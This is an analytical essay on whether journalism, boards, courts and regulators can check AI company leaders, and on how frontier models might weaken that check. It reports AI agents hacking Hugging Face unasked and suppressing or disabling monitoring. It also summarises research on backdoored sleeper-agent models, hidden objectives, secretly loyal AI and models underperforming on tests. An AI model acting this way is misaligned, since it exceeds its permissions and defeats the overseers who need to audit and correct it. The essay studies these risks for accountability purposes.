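|---|---|---|---|
| What was public | A vague statement from the board | Internal memos and the results of over 100 interviews | Newspaper reports and Huang's admission of an affair |
| Who had the power to remove the leader | The nonprofit's directors | A board with mostly new members; a court, if Musk had won | The directors |
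| Who reversed or ignored it | Staff, investors and Microsoft pressed the board to reverse | The board kept Altman | The directors, after pressure from investors, supporters and the White House |
| What remained | New directors and the summary of a review | Evidence on the public record | A security committee, compliance posts and outside investigations |

The public knew very little in the first case and a great deal in the other two, yet all three leaders ended up in office. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, especially since both were included because their chief executive came back. At Uber, where Travis Kalanick never returned, the most influential investors wanted him gone. At OpenAI and Nvidia, the people with money at stake mostly wanted the leader back, and the directors had no comparable backers.

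The Nvidia case is also an imperfect guide to what would happen at a frontier AI company. Nvidia makes chips, and Huang's supporters could call his affairs a private failing and the spying claims unproven. An AI company leader's supporters would find it harder to defend him if leaked documents showed him using AI models to gain power. But a government that benefited from those models might have an even stronger motive to protect him, and its intelligence agencies might hold the only evidence that could settle the matter.

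### Would fuller publicity have kept Altman out?

There is a good argument that publishing the board's evidence would have weakened the staff revolt. The employees who threatened to leave OpenAI complained that they had seen no evidence, and the board never answered Lightcap's assurance that there had been no malfeasance. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman, found that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. If they had published it, employees would have learned that two of their most senior colleagues shared the board's doubts, and Murati would have found it hard to sign a letter demanding the directors' resignation. Some staff might then have waited for an independent review. Since people sign such letters partly because others have signed, even a modest number of early doubters might have kept the total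 well below 700.

The opposite argument is that publishing the memo would not have saved the share sale that employees stood to lose, or made Microsoft withdraw its offer. The memo accused Altman of deceiving colleagues and setting them against one another, and people disagree about whether a successful chief executive should lose his job for that. At Nvidia the public knew about an admitted affair and a reported breach of the code of conduct, and more than 200,000 people still asked for Huang's return.

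Altman's survival after the New Yorker article is weaker evidence for this second answer than it seems, because the directors who had wanted him out had left the board by 2026. It tells us little about what effect the same documents would have had while those directors still held a majority.

Fuller publicity would probably have affected the terms of Altman's return more than whether he returned. If it had left some of the staff undecided, the board might have kept him out until an independent review had finished, and insisted on a written report. But he could still have gone to Microsoft in the meantime, and publishing documents would not have removed that threat. The directors would also have had to publish quickly, because Microsoft announced its offer less than three days after they dismissed him.

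## Governments, regulators and courts: what revelations about AI companies have set in motion

The directors who took back Altman and Huang gave in to people their companies could not do without. Prosecutors, regulators and judges are harder to pressure this way, because they lose nothing when an engineer resigns or an investor sells. Officials opened many inquiries into AI companies in 2025 and 2026. By early December 2026 the results included subpoenas, lawsuits and one very large settlement, but no chief executive of a frontier AI company had lost his job because of the inquiries.

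### Who can compel what

| Body | What it can demand | What it can impose | Can it remove an executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony | Lawsuits seeking fines and changes in conduct | Only through a court, and mainly at charities |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers | Documents and sworn testimony | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices | Only through a court or a settlement, mostly in fraud cases |
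| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Documents and sworn testimony | Fines and lawsuits over breaches of securities law | Yes, usually through a court |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, by committee subpoena | Nothing directly, though it can refer a refusal to prosecutors | No |
| Courts | Whatever bears on a case before them | Damages, orders, fines and prison | Yes, in narrow circumstances |
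| European Commission | Documents and access to models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and limits on selling a model in the EU | No |

The SEC comes closest to having the power to dismiss a chief executive. It can ask a federal court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as a director or officer of a public company, even if that person controls most of the votes. In September 2018 it sued Elon Musk over a tweet claiming that he had secured the money to take Tesla private. He settled within days. He and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he gave up the chairmanship for three years but stayed on as chief executive. Even a full bar would have left him his shares, and a barred founder with most of the votes could choose his own replacement. The SEC can also act only on breaches of securities law, and a chief executive who secretly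 used a model to influence an election might not have misled investors.

Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director whom another court has already convicted of a felony connected to the job or found disloyal to the company. Only the company or one of its shareholders can ask for this. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, but SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so the court cannot remove its directors.

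Attorneys general have more power over charities than over ordinary companies, and New York's used it against an entrenched leader. In April 2019 the news site The Trace, working with the New Yorker, reported that insiders at the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun lobby, had enriched themselves at its expense. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, opened an investigation that month and sued in 2020. The NRA's board stood by Wayne LaPierre, who had run it for about three decades, but he resigned in January 2024, days before the trial and almost five years after the story. A judge later barred him from paid office there for ten years. James had promised to look into the NRA before the story appeared, so the reporting was not the only cause.

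If an executive ignores a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to refer him for contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. A committee that wants documents from a company the president favours might have to sue for them.

### California's and Delaware's hold over OpenAI

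A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide in 2025 whether to object to its restructuring, and they used that decision to obtain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker voting rights. It also lets him meet senior managers every quarter, but it does not let him dismiss anyone. A San Francisco court settles disputes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

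Under the strongest condition, the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony counts against that claim, although the reasons for the delays are not public.

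Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had fought the restructuring, had other reasons for doubt. It found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and the committee's members serve part time. Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October 2026, but in September it had not yet named one. Instead, it had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

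These conditions are quite a poor fit for the hypothetical case of leaders secretly misusing a model, because a chief executive could use a model for his own ends without releasing it. The committee also has a right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions, which might cover such use, but OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as such.

A less striking clause might be more useful to a reporter. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact, and he reserved all his rights. If a newspaper proved that the company had hidden something important from him in 2025, he could argue in court that his consent no longer held. It is hard to guess how far a judge would go, because unwinding the restructuring would also hurt new investors who have put in a great deal of money since then.

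### What reporters found first

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Within a day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general wrote to 12 leading AI companies (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children, under a power it uses for studies. The quickest result came before any official got involved, when Meta deleted the rules, and Mark Zuckerberg kept his job.

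An older Meta scandal better shows what states can get if they persist. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, two months after the Wall Street Journal published its first stories from Frances Haugen's documents, and 42 of them sued in 2023. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which settled claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. The settlement came almost five years after the investigation began, and Zuckerberg was still chief executive.

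Canada got OpenAI to change its policies much faster. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had flagged the account of the alleged gunman in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2025 but had not told the police. Canadian regulators demanded changes, and OpenAI agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). OpenAI may have moved so fast because it gave up little by agreeing and public anger over the killings was intense.

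The June 2026 investigation of OpenAI by 42 attorneys general had more mixed origins. New York served the subpoena days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, writes that the subpoena demanded records on advertising, user data, the treatment of minors and elderly people, and internal policies. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes a Wall Street Journal list that also includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users.

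Some of these subjects match what journalists had exposed. In 2025 the New York Times had written about people whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged and about Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with it, though his parents' lawsuit made much of his story public. Others came from OpenAI, which withdrew an overly flattering version of its model in April 2025 and announced its plans for advertising.

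The New Yorker's account of Altman's honesty appeared two months before the subpoena, but neither list mentions it, unless "company policies" was meant to cover it. A simple explanation is that consumer protection law lets states act when a company deceives or harms its customers, and a chief executive who misleads his own directors has not obviously done either. Leaders who used a frontier model to gain power might escape these laws for the same reason, unless they also lied to the public about the model.

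By late 2026 the 42 states had not announced a joint lawsuit, and OpenAI said it was cooperating. Eight states sued separately on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also want a court to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. This request goes well beyond the harms they allege, and no court has yet tested the allegations or the request.

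### After the Hugging Face hack

The biggest official response of 2026 started with an announcement by Hugging Face, not a newspaper story. The company said in July that someone had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own models had done it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI took a week to realise this, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

| When (2026) | Who acted | What they did |
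|---|---|---|
| By 3 August | 15 Republican attorneys general | Told Altman to preserve records |
| September | California's attorney general | Opened a formal investigation |
| September | Senator Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | Asked a judge to stop OpenAI developing new models without outside approval |
| End of September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena on OpenAI |
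| 14 October | FTC | Subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 2 November | Delaware's Department of Justice | Served a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI's Sam Altman to preserve records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Delaware's Department of Justice issued a subpoena in its probe of OpenAI, a year after it had let the company's restructuring go ahead (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

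Not all of the government action was a reaction to the hack. Florida had sued both OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, after a shooting at Florida State University whose suspect had used ChatGPT. The FTC's investigation was already under way when OpenAI made its announcement, according to Axios. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news of the FTC's subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports the agency's confirmation. The demands run to more than 50 pages each, and the FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. In this case, reporters told the public about an investigation that the agency hadn't needed them to start.

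Florida's request is the most drastic, and it relies heavily on public statements. Its lawyers quoted Altman's own calls for a slowdown and the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the lawyers presented the motion as an answer to the defendants' own plea for government control. Coxon posted on 8 September, and the state cited him in court within three weeks, without any journalist in between. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported the request. If he grants it, OpenAI will need outside approval for its models, but Altman will still run the company.

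California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which Bonta calls a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem every major lab has found.

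Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of the 81 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $202,500, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a judge instead counted each Californian the company had misled as a separate violation, a million people would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion. The order to change its practices probably matters more than either figure, because if OpenAI defied it, a judge could hold the company in contempt and keep raising the fines or jail the people responsible.

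Bonta built part of his case on OpenAI's own publications. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Officials don't have to authenticate leaked documents when the defendant has published the evidence itself, which helps explain why they moved faster here than after many exposés. The case also gives other companies a reason to publish less. Admitting that an AI system escaped a test is embarrassing, but a chief executive who had been deliberately abusing that system would have far more reason to keep quiet, so officials would need a reporter or a witness.

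### What weakens this channel

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down and describes the technology as vital to the national interest. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Public opinion has not changed the White House's position so far. In 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, which told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but states that expect a federal lawsuit have to budget for their legal defense.

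The president also has great influence over federal agencies. He dismissed the FTC's Democratic commissioners in 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's new AI task force, which seems to exist more to promote American industry than to regulate it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Ferguson has nevertheless subpoenaed both companies, and he has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they direct in security tests end up hacking someone. It is less clear what the FTC would do about a company leader whom the president wanted to protect, as he had wanted to protect Huang.

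On 29 September the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Huang and Sundar Pichai. They promised "robust internal controls", and the Associated Press reported that these include an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may do some good at a company whose leaders mean well, but with an entrenched leadership it relies on the signatories to restrain themselves. It also lets the government say that the problem is already being dealt with.

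The industry spends heavily on politics too. Brockman gave $25 million to the committee Leading the Future before his staff objected. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress, and other politicians will have noticed. When states sue, OpenAI replies that it wants rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". Such rules might well be better, but Congress has to write them, and that could take years in which nobody acts against the company in question.

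Governments have also come to depend on these companies. California's agreement with OpenAI is unusually explicit about this, and its opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of benefit to the state every year. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters there. This dependence did not stop Bonta from suing the company a year later. The federal government depends on OpenAI in a different way. The company has a contract with the Pentagon, and a government that relied on a company's models for defence would think hard before prosecuting its leader.

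### What strengthens it

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, their committee chairs will usually be able to get subpoenas issued, and could demand documents that the companies have shown to no one outside. They would probably not be able to enact a law that Trump opposed, since overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. If an executive refused to testify, a contempt referral would go to Trump's Justice Department. Huang's admissions in December, though, came out of hearings held while Republicans still chaired the committees.

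State power may be more durable, because the president can't dismiss an attorney general whom a state's voters elected or pardon state crimes. Ford's pardon protected Nixon from federal prosecution, but no president could do the same for a chief executive whom California or Florida had charged. The state officials who have acted against OpenAI also come from both parties, so neither party's leadership could easily call all of them off. Bonta is a Democrat, while the officials behind Florida's motion and the August letter on Hugging Face are Republicans. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

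Attorneys general have ambitions and donors like other politicians, and some run for higher office. So an attorney general may pursue a famous company for the headlines, or leave it alone because it employs thousands of voters.

Foreign governments do not depend on American elections. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, including by ordering a model off the European market. But Washington may retaliate. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, and later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Hearings abroad, such as the one in Australia's parliament in October 2026, can put questions on the record but have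 little hold over an executive who lives in San Francisco. A European sales ban would also not stop a model's makers from using it privately at home.

### Rules that require someone to act

In nearly every case so far, the official who opened an inquiry was free not to. A few newer rules give officials less discretion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who assess or manage those risks when they take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and report the concerns raised there to their officers and directors every quarter.

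The law covers only safety staff, so an engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct. Its list of people to tell leaves out journalists and the kind of outside researchers to whom OpenAI suspected its three dismissed employees of leaking. Its definition of an incident includes a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but a model that carried out an abusive order from the chief executive would not count until serious harm followed. The most useful part in such a case may be the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because an employee with proof that a company had lied about this could go straight to the attorney general.

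New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois requires audits whether or not there has been a scandal. An audit that checks whether a company follows its own safety plan could easily miss a hidden loyalty trained into a model, because the auditor would not be looking for one.

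Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. These evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers, but the companies decide whom to admit and what to show them. METR's redacted findings at OpenAI suggest that the companies also have a say in what evaluators can publish. An entrenched leadership could end the arrangement. The evaluators' best protection is that people would notice them leaving, provided their contracts let them say why.

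If leaders refused outright, the accord and the evaluators' access would lapse, and nobody could sue over it. An attorney general could still sue the company for breaking the state laws, but the fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A leader who expected a model to bring him lasting power would readily pay that, so the states would need a court order and the threat of contempt. They would also have to know about the refusal. A missed audit is easy to spot because it has a due date, but an unreported incident stays hidden until somebody who saw it talks.

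## What frontier models would change at each step

Frontier models could leave an AI company with fewer people who might become sources for reporters or witnesses for prosecutors, and could let its leaders carry on even when most of the staff objected. Richard Nixon and Travis Kalanick fell because people they needed turned against them. As of December 2026, every AI company's leaders still need such people. We can only forecast whether that will change, and the evidence is much better for some steps of the chain than for others.

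### How a leader could come to need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design would make leaders less dependent on people who can refuse an order.

An AI workforce could replace people and obey a single leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI system to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would reduce productivity. The system will then carry out legal orders that a conscientious engineer would have refused, even though nobody was planning a coup when the company chose this training.

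A leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it on to its successors. Eventually the company's models help design military systems, which then carry the same loyalty.

The third risk is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable models for themselves. A company's staff already use new models months before the public does. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected companies use it to secure their own systems. That was a sensible precaution, and access shared among many partners is far from exclusive, but a chief executive could give the same reason for limiting a model to five users.

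These risks reinforce one another. Obedient systems could insert secret loyalties, and a leader with exclusive access to better models could use them to hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker models.

Press exposure, like a coup, depends on human cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed if the rest each believed that everyone else had accepted the new rulers. A newspaper could break that belief by reporting widespread opposition among the officers. Such a report would not have the same effect on machines that follow orders regardless of what anyone else is doing.

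Davidson also mentions Ghana, where military rulers handed back power after much of society became dissatisfied with their rule. The country could not function well without the dissatisfied citizens' cooperation, but he suggests that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those citizens.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this required AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but no one has shown that an AI workforce could run a company, let alone a country, without people.

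### Fewer people who know

The best figures on how much of an AI company's work AI does come from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4 the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

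Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that AI companies have no standard way to measure how much of this work AI leads, and that using AI to judge AI's work is a risk. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to present Claude as powerful. The index measures tasks, and a company whose AI leads a quarter of its tasks may still employ as many people who know what is going on as it did before.

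METR independently assessed Anthropic that autumn and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

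People already see only a small part of what the AI systems do. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring software checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to humans. Automated monitoring is probably the only practical way to supervise so many agents. But if an executive used them for something improper, the evidence would reach an employee only if the software identified it as a problem.

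In one scenario Anthropic published in June, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to cut back on human review, and removing a reviewer also removes a potential witness.

A leader's plan is more likely to reach a reporter when more people know about it. If *n* people know, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

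| People who know | Chance that at least one talks |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 1 | 2% |

The 2% is invented, and real colleagues influence one another. A leader who chose the five people most loyal to him would face a lower risk than the table shows. The same formula gives the chance that at least one person refuses to take part, so both a leak and a refusal are less likely when a plan needs fewer people.

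The remaining staff may also find it harder to talk. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to expand surveillance, because software can read far more than human investigators can. Anthropic's system monitors AI agents, and nothing published suggests the company uses it to look for leakers, but a company could apply similar software to its employees' messages. OpenAI has already looked for leakers without such software, by asking the safety researchers it suspected to unlock their phones. Employees who believed software was reading everything they wrote might keep quiet even if it worked badly.

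### Getting the story published

At the publication stage, after a reporter has found a source, advanced AI could help a company's leader intimidate journalists, break into a newsroom's systems, or flood the public with false material. Hacking is the best documented of these abilities. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, but a newsroom has different defences, and attacking one carries different legal risks. There is no public evidence that an AI company has used its models against reporters.

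Forged documents could do particular harm, because readers would be less likely to believe a real leak from a newspaper that had published a fake one. Checking documents also takes time, and a newsroom that received a hundred convincing forgeries might reach the genuine memo too late. It is unknown how often newsrooms receive forgeries, because they rarely describe the documents they reject.

In the earlier example from Besley and Prat's model, a leader could afford to silence five outlets at a cost of 20 each. If AI-assisted intimidation cut the cost to 5 per outlet, he could silence twenty. But the model assumes that outlets sell their silence, and a threatened outlet may instead publish the threat along with the story.

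Large-scale deception does not always work either. Orbán's allies had friendly television, captured newspapers and AI-generated videos, and he still lost.

### What readers believe

Once a story is out, the easiest defence is to call it fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but there was little sign of a gain when people had seen it on video. The experiments used politicians, and people might react differently to a chief executive. Video may also lose this advantage as people learn how easily AI can fake it, and the recordings that brought down Nixon and Fujimori would be easier to deny today.

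A leader could also use AI to argue with readers one at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive AI can be. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged text messages about it with either an AI model or a human persuader, assigned at random. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

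| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | Additional shift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and AI still beat them by about four points.

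AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. At full speed it averaged 294 words per message against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could also barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. This puts a newspaper at a disadvantage, because its story may rest on a few facts that took months to verify.

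In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. But a leader facing exposure might not need a lasting effect. Hungary's president resigned eight days after the pardon story, and a chatbot that kept her supporters undecided for a few weeks might have prevented that.

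The experiments differ from a real scandal in several ways. Participants were paid to have these conversations, and most people won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a company's chatbot about the company's leader. The topics were policy proposals, on which people can reasonably disagree, and it is probably harder to talk someone out of believing a document they have read. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people in defense of its own maker.

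A company could more easily reach people who already use its chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 markets, 7% of people said they used AI chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. If someone asked a chatbot whether a story about its maker was true, the answer might leave out the strongest evidence even if everything in it was accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

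Private conversations with a chatbot could also keep a fact from becoming common knowledge, because people who each ask about a story do not know what anyone else was told. This is an inference from how common knowledge works, and the experiments did not measure it. If it is right, a chatbot could slow down collective action without changing many people's opinions.

But a widely used chatbot is also easy to test. Reporters could ask it the same questions that thousands of its users ask, compare the answers with a rival's, and publish any bias they found.

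### Institutions that need the company

After publication, an investigator has to prove what happened. An ordinary subpoena could obtain any message in which the chief executive ordered a secret loyalty, but finding proof in the model itself would be much harder.

Experiments show that developers can plant hidden behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from the larger models. But responding to a date is far simpler than serving one person's interests in situations nobody foresaw. Forethought judged in 2025 that the deception developers could then train into a model was basic and easy to discover. Inserting it also took so much technical work that hiding it in a prominent model would have been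 very difficult.

Detecting a hidden aim in a model depends heavily on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only use the model from outside failed. Reporters have the same access as the team that failed. A prosecutor could demand the access the other three had, but would need experts to use it.

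Forethought worries that even such experts could fail if the company's AI were far ahead of their own. The company that built the model might be the only organisation able to check it properly, and a leader could have the model underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. Neither problem has been shown to exist at a company today.

Governments might also become less willing to investigate. Forethought compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable because they depend less on their citizens' taxes, and a government that earned most of its money from AI companies might likewise stop worrying about what voters thought of those companies. This is a forecast, but the White House's campaign to reinstate Huang suggests that some dependence already exists. A frontier company whose models ran tax offices, hospitals and military planning would have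 a stronger hold on the government than Nvidia did.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more. It is about state laws that make companies publish their safety practices and does not discuss executives who abuse their own models, but press exposure alone is not sufficient to stop such executives either.

A leader wouldn't need to block any single step completely, because small reductions in the probability of each step would compound. In the earlier worked example, which used invented probabilities for five steps, a published story had an 8.4% chance of leading to a lasting sanction. If frontier models cut the probability of each step by a fifth, that chance would fall by two-thirds, to 2.8%.

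### Why the chain might hold, or grow stronger

Leaders won't necessarily benefit more from AI than the people investigating them. If reporters, auditors and prosecutors used it to raise each of those five probabilities by a fifth, the combined probability would rise from 8.4% to about 21%.

Journalists can use frontier models too. A small newsroom with good AI tools might now be able to search and cross-check a leak as large as the Panama Papers. A company could refuse to let its model help investigate its own leaders, but reporters could use a competitor's model, or one that anyone can download and run privately. They could not use the unreleased models that a leader keeps for himself, so they would fall further behind the longer a company held back its best systems. Forethought recommends sharing powerful strategic capabilities with journalists, academics, civil society groups and legislators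 from all parties.

Competition between AI companies also helps. A rival can hire the employees who leave in disgust, test the model they warn about, and gain customers from the scandal. Forethought thinks projects of similar ability could even use their AI systems to monitor one another in high-stakes settings. This protection would weaken if one company got far ahead, which Forethought thinks is likely because training costs are rising and the first company to automate its research could pull away from the others. In late 2026, several companies still sell models of comparable ability. But they share an interest in avoiding regulation, so a company might prefer to stay quiet about a rival's practice if it has adopted the same one.

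Many people inside these companies still know what happens there, and the companies still need them. In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work at Anthropic, all of it under human supervision. In 2026, OpenAI's staff had enough leverage to make its president abandon a political donation. If a leader dismissed such people quickly, each would leave with knowledge of the company, contacts and a grievance. Replacing them gradually might attract less attention, but it would give someone more time to object.

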